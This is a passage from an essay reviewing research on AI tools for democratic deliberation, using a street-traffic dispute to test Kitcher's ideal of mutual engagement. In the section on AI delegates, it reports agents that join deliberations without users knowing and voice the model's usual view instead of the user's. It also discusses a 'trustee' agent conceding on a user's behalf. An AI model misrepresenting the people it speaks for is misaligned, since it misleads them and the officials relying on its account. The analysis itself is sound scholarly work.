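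The street is an easier case because it has only three options and a few dozen people, and someone who knew everyone well might make a decent guess. But the argument about principles still fully applies. If the shopkeeper counts heads and the father gives priority to the worst harm, we can't tell from a description of ideal conditions which of them would change their mind, or whether they would find a third approach.

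Keren makes a different objection, that we have no good reason to adopt the result of an imagined conversation as our standard. People usually defend democracy by its effects or by the equal standing it gives citizens. Taking part may improve citizens' characters, for instance, but nobody's character improves because an official considered what citizens would have said. Actual voting may also pick better policies than other methods. An imaginary procedure could pick even better ones, but we are bad at predicting which it would pick. Keren adds that if consulting imaginary procedures could secure all the benefits of democracy, we would have a powerful argument for abolishing the real ones.

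Arguments from equality do not help either, in Keren's view. A principle of equal rights would let people spend their own money on the research they choose, whatever an ideal assembly preferred. He also replies to Kitcher's later theory of ethics that even if ideal deliberation were the way to find moral principles, those principles might give particular decisions to someone else. The residents might agree, for example, that whoever stands to suffer most should have more say. Keren does see a more modest use for the imagined conversation. If we have reason to think that ideal participants would reject our view, we should check whether we have overlooked somebody's interests.

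These objections are weaker against the procedural reading, because an observer can often tell whether the father was heard and whether the shopkeeper responded to him, even without knowing what perfect deliberators would have decided. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen's related point that we can recognise a reduction in injustice without a picture of the perfectly just society. Kitcher uses the ideal to diagnose flaws in roughly this way.

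Part of Keren's case depends on how badly we predict what engaged residents would conclude. A language model might be able to predict this, and the outcome reading would then be usable. Supporters of that reading could offer two kinds of evidence that models can do this, people's approval of the statements that AI systems write and the accuracy of simulated discussions.

### Approval as evidence

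People often endorse the Habermas Machine's statements, but they do so without having engaged with one another. How much their approval reveals about engaged people depends on how often they would also approve of statements that engaged people would reject. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If *H* is high approval and *E* means that engaged people would accept the statement, then:

odds of *E* after seeing *H* = odds of *E* before × P(*H* | *E*) / P(*H* | not *E*)

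Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of *E* are even at first and residents approve 90 percent of the statements that engaged residents would accept. If they also approve 75 percent of the statements that engaged residents would reject, the ratio is 1.2, and high approval raises the probability of *E* only from 50 to 55 percent. If they approve just 30 percent of those statements, the probability rises to 75 percent. We therefore can't tell how strongly a high approval rate supports *E* without measuring how often residents approve statements that engaged residents would reject.

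Written statements may win agreement too easily. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and drafted a policy on swarms of AI agents. The written policies readily satisfied the simulated people, and every discussion ended at the earliest round allowed because the agents already agreed. Disagreement lasted only when the researchers replaced the written policy with a fixed budget, so that more money for one priority meant less for another. Real people may be harder to please. But a statement that commits nobody to anything is easy to approve, and the shopkeeper and the father could both endorse "a balanced approach to traffic" while still disagreeing about Saturdays.

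Approval can also be too low. The shopkeeper might reject weekday access today but accept it after talking with the father for an hour. A fairer test would compare ratings of a tool's statement from people who had only used the tool with ratings from people who had just learned about one another's situations in a long, well-moderated discussion.

### Simulating the discussion

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether AI agents can stand in for a deliberating public. They gave language models the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. On average, the share of agents favouring a position differed by 29 percentage points from the share in the matching group of real respondents. When the surveys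 showed one group more favourable than another, the agents got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons, got it wrong in 51 and tied in 10.

The researchers then put the agents in rooms of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of debate. The discussions looked good: agents gave reasons and answered one another, and between 35 and 50 percent switched sides. But when the researchers repeated the debates and showed each agent only its own earlier remarks, the average balance of opinion at the end was nearly the same as before in five of the six models tested. Hearing the others made a small difference in individual rooms, mostly on the one question that divided the agents. A one-line reminder of their starting position also prevented much of the change in opinion.

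This result matters for the outcome reading. If simulated residents would have moved to the same position without hearing from anyone, their final position does not show where mutual engagement would lead. Ratings of the discussion would not reveal the problem, because rooms in which no agent changed its mind scored about as well as the others on most measures of quality.

Jang and colleagues also compared simulated deliberation with a real case, the deliberative poll South Korea held in 2017 about two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They built agents from the records of 498 people who had answered the poll's first survey. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed over the later surveys. A real poll is not Kitcher's ideal conversation either, but if a simulation fails to reproduce what actual people did, there is little reason to trust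 its account of what ideal people would do. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments and perspectives instead, which is close to the modest role Keren leaves for imagined deliberation.

### Delegates with a person behind them

An AI delegate has one advantage over a simulated citizen because it represents somebody who can correct it. Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues built, relies on this. Each user's agent interviews them and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks for open deliberations and joins those for which it judges it has enough information. It can do this without the user knowing, although a weekly email asks them to review one of its recent actions.

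When Low and colleagues wrote their report in May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They had no direct measure of whether the opinions were faithful to users' views, so they measured how similar the opinions were to each other. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 within a deliberation. Opinions written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The topic-interview group contained only 33 opinions, and people who sit through an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, the pattern suggests that when agents don't know the user's view of a subject, they sometimes give the model's usual view instead.

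Users rarely corrected them. Only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents had ever revised one. The others may have been content or may never have looked, and the figures are consistent with either. Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it writes afterwards, so earlier misrepresentations stay in place unless the user finds and corrects each one.

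Anthis and colleagues asked people directly. In their main experiment, 746 American adults each used three different methods to help divide an AI safety budget among four priorities.

| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then debated for them | 6.9 |
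| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

The researchers calculate that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. On the ten-point satisfaction scale in the table, the agents closed only about half the gap. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't say, though one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

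This is better evidence of fidelity than Habermolt's, but only of fidelity to what people wanted beforehand. No participant met another human in any of the three processes, so the experiment could not show what engaged people would have decided. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. The small difference suggests that people can be influenced by a debate they did not join. It doesn't show whether they gave weight to what anyone else wanted, and the other parties were simulated.

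A further experiment raises doubts about the results themselves. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 budget discussions among agents for simulated people and varied the agents' instructions. They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chooses 25 percent for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. People had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or demand specific numbers. Agents that spoke later and agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence.

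None of these factors should matter in an ideal conversation, and the effect of cooperation conflicts with Kitcher's standard. If the shopkeeper tells her agent to be stubborn and the father tells his to be considerate, the result will tend to favour the shopkeeper's position. Participants also seemed to like a forceful representative. Those with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred sending an agent to taking part themselves. Such an agent resembles a lawyer pressing a client's case, which is useful but different from finding out what the client would accept after understanding the other side.

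Better models may represent people more accurately, but it would still be unclear what accuracy means. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies an old distinction in political theory to AI representatives. A delegate, in this narrower sense, acts as a mouthpiece for constituents, while a trustee follows their own judgement about what is best, as Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would. If the shopkeeper's agent is a mouthpiece, it will keep asking for cars every day, because that is what she wanted when it interviewed her. The agents' agreement will then reflect what the residents wanted before any of them engaged with each other.

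If her agent is a trustee, it may predict that she would accept weekday access once she knew about the asthma, and concede the weekend on her behalf. The ideal conversation might well reach the same answer. But she has not changed her mind, and she cannot tell a correct prediction from a betrayal. To find out which it was, someone would have to tell her about the girl and ask what she wants now, which would start the conversation her agent was supposed to replace.

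## Whether participants come to understand and care about one another

Kitcher's first two tests, accurate grasp and adjustment, need separate evidence. The shopkeeper could learn about the girl's asthma and still not care, or feel sorry for the father without knowing what he wants.

### What would count as evidence

| Evidence | On the street | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Someone states an opponent's view, and the opponent accepts the statement | The shopkeeper explains the father's worry, and he says she has it right | Accurate grasp |
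| Someone reports empathy towards people who disagree | The shopkeeper says she can feel for neighbours who want the cars gone | A step towards adjustment |
| Someone changes a preference and gives another person's need as the reason | The shopkeeper gives up Saturday deliveries because the girl plays outside at weekends | Adjustment |

A changed preference with a stated reason is the best evidence of the three, although the shopkeeper might mention the girl only to look considerate.

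The main results for the three tools don't measure whether participants came to understand or care about one another. Polis records votes, and the researchers behind generative social choice asked people how well a statement captured their own opinion. The Habermas Machine's designers came closer, because they surveyed people after the sessions. Tessler and colleagues report that participants said they had learned about other viewpoints and that most of the time they felt they had influenced the outcome. But a person who says she learned about other viewpoints may have misunderstood them, and only the people who hold those views could tell her so. Critics have also complained that the study didn't measure empathy or trust.

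Approving a statement does not show whether participants understand one another. The shopkeeper could approve of "weekday access, with due regard for health" without knowing whose health is at stake, or could explain the father's position perfectly and still reject it. Agreement does not show understanding either, since people also give way when they are outnumbered. Zaghouani likewise concludes from criticism of the Habermas Machine that endorsement alone is not enough to judge the quality of a deliberation.

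### Arguing the other side's case

An ideological Turing test comes close to the first kind of evidence. In this test, people argue for a view they reject and try to convince judges that they hold it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, tried this with 203 students. Each defended either their own position or the opposite one on a divisive policy, such as abortion law. Some wrote a statement, and others debated another student in an anonymous chat. Participants then judged who had argued better and who was pretending.

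Before and after the exercise, the students rated how warmly they felt towards someone who disagreed with them. Those who wrote in favour of the other side felt 0.45 standard deviations warmer immediately afterwards, but the researchers could not detect this effect a few weeks later. Those who debated from the other side still felt 0.37 standard deviations warmer after a few weeks. The researchers held the debates first and the writing sessions later instead of assigning students at random, so this difference may not be due to the debating. Only 52 students took part in the writing sessions, which would have made a lasting effect of writing harder to detect.

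The students who impressed the judges did not change more than the others. If being able to state an opponent's case made people care about the opponent, the students who pretended most convincingly should have warmed to their opponents the most. A tool could therefore teach the shopkeeper to present the father's case well without changing how she feels about him.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that playing devil's advocate against an AI temporarily lowered people's understanding of the other side's perspective by 0.53 standard deviations. People's opinions and feelings became less polarised when they instead defended their own view and the AI presented the opposing one. One possible reason is that people who have to invent the opposing case learn nothing beyond what they already imagined it to be.

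### When an AI supplies the considerate words

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment that used AI during the conversation itself. In October 2022, the researchers invited 1,574 Americans to chat about gun laws with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, one person had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. At every other turn, the assistant suggested three rewordings of the message that person was about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner could reasonably see things differently, and one was simply more polite. The user could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original. Users accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

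People whose chat partner had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. The assistant's users did not rate the conversation more highly. Both groups became more willing to respect opponents in general. The increase among partners was 2.5 points overall and about 6 in the longest chats, and the increase among users was similar. The assistant had no effect on participants' positions on gun laws. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

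These results complicate the first kind of evidence. Suppose the shopkeeper types that she won't go bankrupt over a cough. The assistant suggests, "I can see how much your daughter's health worries you, but my shop depends on deliveries," and she sends that instead. The father may now feel understood, though she has made no effort to understand him. His feeling is evidence that she understands him only if she found the words herself. Still, she chose to send the kinder version, and reading it may have improved her attitude toward him, which would fit the rise in respect among users.

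A later study, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), tested an AI as a mediator. The average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI sent a message, while human mediators' messages had no significant effect. Someone walked away in 26 of the 55 disputes with the AI mediator and 29 of the 50 with a human, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When both sides could gain from a deal, the AI also helped them earn more points in total. Somebody must have worked out what each side valued most, but it may have been the mediator. The disputants could have become calmer and earned more points without understanding each other.

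### The self-reflection trial

In a trial published in October 2026, the AI helped people prepare for a discussion and then left them to it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, recruited Americans to discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work or study to keep Medicaid health coverage, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Participants read a short factual introduction and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

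- The control group watched an unrelated video.
- The writing group answered three questions. What was their view, and why? What did they know, not know or merely assume? How might someone with a different view argue?
- The AI group talked through the same questions with a chatbot.

The chatbot ran on Gemma 4, an open Google model, with instructions to stay strictly neutral and reply in two or three sentences. It could raise one opposing consideration or ask how an opponent might reason, but it was told not to keep adding objections or push anyone to become more moderate.

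The researchers then put participants from the same condition into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat without AI. They tried to include at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy in each group, but many groups discussing public broadcasting were one-sided because too few participants wanted to end the funding. The study was completed by 1,173 people in 391 groups.

One participant who favoured the Medicaid rule told the chatbot that health was the greatest source of wealth. The chatbot asked how this fitted with requiring people to work before the government helped them, and the participant saw that the argument was circular. In the group chat, the same person said the rule might be unfair to people too ill to work, and their support for it fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale. This looks like someone changing a preference and citing other people's needs as a reason.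 But the researchers picked the example to illustrate how the chatbot worked, and support fell further, from 5 to 3, for the person from the writing group they used as a comparison. The sick people were also hypothetical, so nobody in the group had asked for their own needs to be considered.

### Better discussions

To compare the discussions, Li and colleagues used the Discourse Quality Index, a scoring scheme based on Habermas's ideas. A language model scored each relevant message on seven features:

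- whether it responded to other people
- how fully it justified its claims
- whether it appealed to the common good
- respect for the groups the policy affects
- respect for other people's proposals
- respect for counterarguments
- effort to build consensus

Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, so about 62 percent of them did better than the median control group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had prepared in writing. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The gains came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the chatbot's advantage was 0.38 over the control groups and 0.30 over the writing groups. In one-sided groups, the chatbot made almost no difference.

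This is good evidence that a short conversation with an AI can improve a later conversation between people, but it is less clear that the improvement was in mutual understanding. When the researchers tested the seven features separately, none differed significantly between the AI and control groups. The clearest difference was that the AI groups justified their claims more fully than the writing groups, which people can do without taking any interest in one another.

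The scoring has weaknesses too. Gemma 4 did both the coaching and the scoring, so its scores may have been biased towards a style its own questions encouraged. Scores from a second model and from human raters broadly matched its totals. But on respect for affected groups, perhaps the feature closest to caring about others, the correlation between human and AI scores was only 0.05 in a sample of 89 messages. Most messages received the same score on this feature, which left little variation to compare.

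The index also undervalues stories, because it treats a reason as inferior if it is "merely an illustration". If the father described a night in hospital without drawing a conclusion, he would lose points for the message most likely to move the shopkeeper. Puschmann et al. (2026) count storytelling and emotion as forms of deliberation in their own right. They found that language models can recognise them, though the signs are subtler than those of a reasoned argument.

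### Empathy and understanding in the trial

Li and colleagues also asked people directly how much they could empathise with someone who held the opposite view, and how well they understood that person's reasons. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the AI group's answers were. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant on its own.

| Question and comparison | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
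|---|---|---|
| Empathy, compared with the control group | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Empathy, compared with the writing group | 0.15* | 0.15* |
| Understanding, compared with the control group | 0.16* | 0.13 |
| Understanding, compared with the writing group | 0.17* | 0.13 |

The significant effects are small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Before the discussion, the AI group reported understanding opponents' reasons better than both other groups did, but its empathy was significantly higher than that of the writing group only. After the discussion, only that difference in empathy was still significant. The researchers made 18 comparisons in each survey and did not correct for the roughly one that would look significant by chance.

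Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave the AI group some of the benefits of discussion in advance, and that the other groups caught up once they had talked to real people. That may be true of understanding, where the gaps narrowed slightly. It fits the empathy results less well, since the AI group's lead over the control group grew from 0.07 to 0.14, although neither figure was statistically significant.

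People may also misjudge their own understanding. Written reflection lowered participants' ratings of their understanding of the policy by 0.20 standard deviations relative to the control group. The drop came mainly from people who had written that there were things they did not know. After seven minutes, they were probably just more aware of the gaps in their knowledge. Similarly, the shopkeeper might rate her understanding of the father lower just as she begins to grasp how complicated his life is.

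The trial gives another reason not to measure agreement instead of understanding. Opinions changed by almost the same total amount in all three conditions, so a study that recorded only opinions would have found no difference between them. One participant in the AI group opposed facial recognition as strongly at the end as at the beginning, but had taken in part of the other side's case, telling the others that the technology could help find missing people.

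These results support using AI to prepare people to talk to one another, but they do not show that a mediator that keeps people apart, such as the Habermas Machine, would have the same effect. The survey questions were also about "someone" with the opposite view rather than the two people in the chat, so the answers could reflect a kinder attitude towards opponents in general. In Kitcher's account, participants respond to what particular people want.

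### What people achieve by talking

To judge any of these tools, we need to know how far people come to understand one another when humans run the discussion. Li and colleagues cite 2003 research on citizens' juries by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, in which people's attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussions. Admirers of citizens' assemblies, by contrast, tend to credit the conversation itself. The research concerned attitudes to the issue, so empathy could have followed a different pattern.

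*The Empty Chair* (2025) offers a more direct measure. Delegates discussing sustainability used a language model to raise perspectives missing from the room. Their average rating of their own empathy towards people with different views rose from 5.47 to 6.11, and their rating of how well they could hear, understand and respect opposing arguments rose from 5.37 to 6.00. However, they had spent much of the day in other discussions before using the tool, and they credited both the tool and one another. There was no comparison group, so the tool's effect can't be separated from that of the human discussion.

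The delegates' increases compare the same people before and after the event, while the quarter-point differences in the reflection trial are between groups that had all talked. Setting the two side by side therefore can't show that assemblies work better. The trial's control group is the fairest baseline for the chatbot, because its members had the same ten-minute conversation without preparation. By the end, the AI group's lead over the control group in empathy and understanding was small and uncertain. A well-run assembly, which lasts for days, would be a much more demanding comparison.

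### Relationships on the Camden panel

Between September 2025 and March 2026, the London borough of Camden tried Waves, a method that alternates between mass online participation and discussion in a small panel. The subject was adult social care. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 residents said online what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. A panel of 41, selected to be broadly representative of the borough, then met online to hear from experts and discuss the results. Over 550 residents commented on the panel's early ideas, and 30 panel members returned to write the final recommendations.

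*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that led the project, describes participants bonding during the panel's first sessions. Some discussions took place in audio-only rooms on a platform called PSi. The platform did not have a facilitator in each room, but it nudged people who had not spoken. The organisers concluded that starting on video had been crucial because people could then remember who they were talking to. Several participants said they would have preferred to see one another throughout.

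Without facilitators, some groups sat in silence at first, but they improved with practice. Between 83 and 93 percent of participants said they had had opportunities to share their views, but one participant noticed that two others "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. If the father had been one of those two, nobody would have learned about the asthma, even if the rest of the group got on well.

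Camden Council decided that PSi was not fit for its purpose and held the last phase entirely on Zoom. Residents also hardly used an AI tool for looking up facts about social care. The bonding so took place largely among people who could see one another and had trained facilitators to help them. This is encouraging for online deliberation but gives little support to the idea that AI can replace a facilitator.

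At the end, 83 percent of the panel said their perspective on their own role in social care had changed a lot, and everyone felt that their views had been taken into account. These answers concern the subject and the process, so they do not show how well panel members understood one another.

The members' own words, quoted in Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), are more revealing. A gay panel member describes worrying about being open with care workers because of how they might react. Another member calls it "absolutely awful" that people of colour might receive worse treatment. If someone had ranked "choice and control" higher after hearing the first remark, that would be evidence of adjustment. But the council arranged the quotations by theme, so a reader cannot tell who was responding to whom. It was also fairly easy for members to sympathise with one another on this subject, since almost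 anyone may need care one day, whereas few residents of the street will ever have both a shop to keep open and a child with asthma to look after.

### Hearing the person behind the opinion

Demos's observation about video fits other evidence that people respond to more than the content of an opinion. In the experiment with *Agora*, the tool that teaches people to find what others could accept, some participants could explore the reasons and recorded voices behind each position, while others saw only how much support each proposal had. *Agora* reports that the first group rated their understanding of others' perspectives higher. They also came to think of consensus as an overlap between positions that people really held, while the second group continued to think of it mainly as a number.

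An official who reads only scores from Polis or a short slate from generative social choice is in much the same position as the people who saw only support totals. Adding reasons and voices would probably help the official understand the residents, but it would not help the residents understand one another unless they heard the recordings too.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) found something similar in interviews. Participants felt more empathy when they could hear more of other people's life stories, and one said that audio made the emotions easier to understand. People who couldn't see the others called the process "so impersonal" and wondered whether the others were real. This doubt is a serious obstacle for any mediator that relays everything as text, since the shopkeeper has little reason to give up her Saturday deliveries for a child who might not exist. But hearing more did not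 always increase respect. Participants respected people who dealt with counterarguments and connected their experience to the policy, and were critical of those who seemed confused or relied on outdated ideas about men and women.

### Do participants have to be virtuous already?

Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, raises a difficulty for Kitcher's standard. The ideal conversation is supposed to include everyone, but it also requires virtuous participants, and many of the people affected by a decision may not be virtuous. Suppose one resident of the street cares only about his own parking space. The group is not mutually engaged if he takes part as he is, but the conversation is no longer inclusive if the others leave him out. Kitcher's early version seems to exclude him, since it rules out voters who are absorbed in their own wishes.

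Kitcher could reply that the conversation needs to include the resident's perspective but not necessarily the resident himself, so someone more considerate could speak for him. But that person might misunderstand what he wants, and he would not be there to correct the mistake, which would put accurate grasp at risk.

A better reply is that aids such as the reflection chatbot might help people acquire the necessary virtues along the way. In Li and colleagues' trial, the AI group scored higher on discussion quality from the weakest speakers to the strongest, whereas written reflection seemed to help mainly those near the top. If later trials confirm this pattern, groups could admit people who are not yet good at engaging with others and prepare them before the discussion.

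But the evidence for this reply is limited. The trial's participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk politics with strangers, so they were probably more willing to engage than the man with the parking space. A rewording assistant might make him sound considerate without changing what he wants, which would make it harder for the others to notice that he was not engaged. Since the effects of the 2022 experiment disappeared within three months, he might also need help before every meeting.

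Expecting mutual engagement may also be unfair to people whom the dispute has already hurt. The father has spent nights in hospital with his daughter, and he may find it harder than anyone to consider a shop's delivery schedule sympathetically. Kitcher's standard still requires him to, and a strictly neutral chatbot would ask him to imagine the shopkeeper's reasons as readily as it asked her to imagine his.

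## What happens to minority objections

Suppose the father does what Kitcher asks, considers the shopkeeper's deliveries sympathetically, and still objects to cars at weekends. Most of his neighbours disagree with him. A group looking for a widely acceptable statement could treat his objection in four ways:

| Fate | On the street | Do Kitcher's conditions permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The others consider the asthma and reply with a reason or a new proposal | Yes, even if they refuse, provided they gave his want real weight |
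| Accommodated in the text | The statement now limits cars to weekdays | Yes, if the others understood why he wanted the change |
| Recorded as dissent | The statement supports daily access and adds that two residents object because of the fumes | Yes, but only after a search for something all can accept has failed |
| Lost in general wording | The statement calls for "a balanced approach to traffic" | No |

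Kitcher does not discuss group statements, so the last column is based on his conditions for an ideal conversation. Under those conditions, people can answer an objection without giving in to it. For example, if the father believed that fumes linger for days, a neighbour could answer him by correcting that mistake with measurements proving that they clear overnight.

A change to the text is weaker evidence of engagement, because the shopkeeper's side might accept a weekday limit just to end the meeting. If dissent were recorded, both sides would still have to explain their schemes of balancing. General wording fails because it would hide both the child's illness and any remaining disagreement.

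### How much of the statement goes to the minority

Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, measured the minority's influence from the wording of the machine's statements. They used software that turns a text into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question they converted a plain yes, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and a plain no, then drew a line between the two. A text's position along this line shows roughly how far it leans towards yes or no. The positions of participants' written opinions correlated at 0.64 with their ratings of the issue, so they account for about 41 percent of the variation in those ratings.

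The researchers then estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the position of the group statement. Suppose the opinions in favour of cars average 100 on the line and those against average 0. A statement at 71 gives the opponents a weight of 0.29, and one at 64 gives them 0.36.

Tessler and colleagues found that the minority made up 29 percent of a divided group on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the Habermas Machine's first statements. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36, more than its share of the group. They suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority then criticises it, and the revision moves towards the critics. This is good evidence that dissenters can change the text, and it counts against the suspicion that the system simply writes up the majority's view.

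But the line shows only how far a draft leans towards yes or no, which leaves out most of what makes up a reason. After the father's critique, a revised draft might allow cars "with some limits", which would move the text towards his side without mentioning asthma. Another draft might keep daily access but move the loading point away from the girl's window and make drivers switch off their engines. That draft would come closer to answering him, yet it could sit nearer the majority's end of the line. A rise or fall in the minority's weight therefore doesn't show whether a draft has answered its objection.

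The explainer *habermas machine* calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc", though it considers some demonstration of neutrality important. The outside judges, who read the statements themselves, found that the machine had no clear advantage over human mediators in including the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues point out in their later paper that designers could amplify minority voices by changing the rule that combines the rankings. Even then, the father's neighbours would not have to reply to him.

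### Why opinion moved towards the majority

People disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, depending on the experiment, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. On balance, then, opinion moved towards the majority, even though the revised statements moved towards the minority.

The minority sometimes won people over. In the virtual citizens' assembly, support rose from 39 to 51 percent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK, and from 42 to 57 percent for encouraging national pride, although the evidence for the second change was weaker. These figures cover the whole assembly, so some groups may have started with a majority in favour.

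Two comparisons help show whether the machine caused the changes. In one, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediator, and their groups did not become less divided. In the other, opinions also converged in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. According to the explainer, human mediators increased agreement by about as much as the machine did. Tessler and colleagues conclude that convergence may come from caucus mediation itself rather than from anything particular to the machine.

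That is plausible, but the comparison with human mediators was exploratory, and participants in those rounds had also read a statement by the machine. Both comparisons measured whether groups converged, and a group can converge on either the majority's or the minority's position.

The shift could reflect persuasion, if people found a draft's reasons convincing, or conformity, if the draft showed them that they were outnumbered. Some of the evidence favours persuasion. People who saw a larger share of majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority, so repetition alone probably did not cause the shift. The people who read one another's opinions could also have worked out which view had the most support, but they did not converge. Still, a single winning statement may be enough to show dissenters where the group stands, and it carries an authority that four separate opinions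 lack.

Participants' own accounts do not settle the matter either. In 30 percent of rounds they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60 percent they said it had not changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the better expression of their current view. Some may have chosen it because they found it better written. Those who endorsed the statement more strongly also moved further towards the others' initial positions. Tessler and colleagues infer that a good statement of common ground allows people to shift their perspective, but a person who likes to go along with a group would also endorse its statement and move towards its views.

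A measure from *Beyond Polarization* (2026) could narrow the possibilities. It compares the order of people's opinions before and after a deliberation, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose five residents rate their support for cars at 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1. If everyone moves up by one point, no pair changes order and τ stays at 1. If the person at 6 hears about the asthma and drops to 3 while the others don't change their ratings, two of the ten pairs reverse and τ falls to (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A value near 1 would suggest that the group had shifted in the same direction, while a lower value would suggest that particular people had changed rank.

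Even this would not reveal their motives, because a timid dissenter who switched to the majority's side would also lower τ. A better test of conformity would give everyone the same reasons and vary only whether they believed most of the group supported the statement.

### Minority views in summaries of public input

In a group of five, the father can at least look for his objection in the draft. In a large consultation, an official may read only a model's summary of thousands of comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models write such summaries. The researchers collected written opinions from 1,000 Americans for each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They also asked each person whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country.

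Each model summarised the opinions. A smaller model, trained on human ratings of earlier summaries, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each person's opinion. All the models represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than they represented everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for the question about AI.

The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, whatever their writers believed about them. The average gap for these was 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers picked the same proportion of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so comparing a small group with a large one does not explain the larger gaps.

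A gap of 0.08 is substantial in this test, because the best and worst models' overall scores differed by only about 0.07. But the scores are rough, because the scoring model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's. Any short summary of 1,000 opinions must also leave something out, and even a fair one might give rare opinions less room. The results show that summaries represent minority views less well, but not that they give those views less than their proportional share. They also don't show whether a summary dropped an objection or only softened it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

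The two kinds of minority opinion hardly overlapped. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, saying for example that they were not sure and needed more data. The researchers think this made their views easier to overlook. The unusual opinions included one that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and people with unusual opinions often did not realise how rare their views were. An objection can therefore be at risk of being overlooked because the person raising it is unsure or because nobody else has thought of it.

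An official reading a summary might not notice that minority objections are missing. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research in which systems could suppress minority viewpoints and still produce summaries with similar overall meaning. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) similarly argues that standard quality measures for summaries of parliamentary debates do not adequately capture whose positions are left out.

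Counting supporters and opponents is not enough to catch the problem. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about what shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 93 to 96 percent accuracy. But when they named each comment's main argument, the average number of different themes ranged from 137 for one model to 237 for another.

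The lists of themes also had little in common. On a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, two lists from different models scored 0.03 on average, compared with 0.13 for two lists from the same model given differently worded instructions. Part of the difference may be vocabulary, since one model could use "cost burden" where another uses "economic impact". Still, an official could get the correct number of shopkeepers who oppose a rule but a different account of their reasons depending on which model the agency uses.

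The models disagreed much less when they had to choose from 17 categories drawn up by human experts. Najera and colleagues argue that the categories suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. If a comment makes three arguments and the model has to choose one category, the label leaves out the other two arguments. The researchers also had a person label 40 of the comments and then reconsider after seeing the models' labels. The person's revisions often introduced interpretations that none of the models had offered. This supports keeping human readers involved, though the study had only one.

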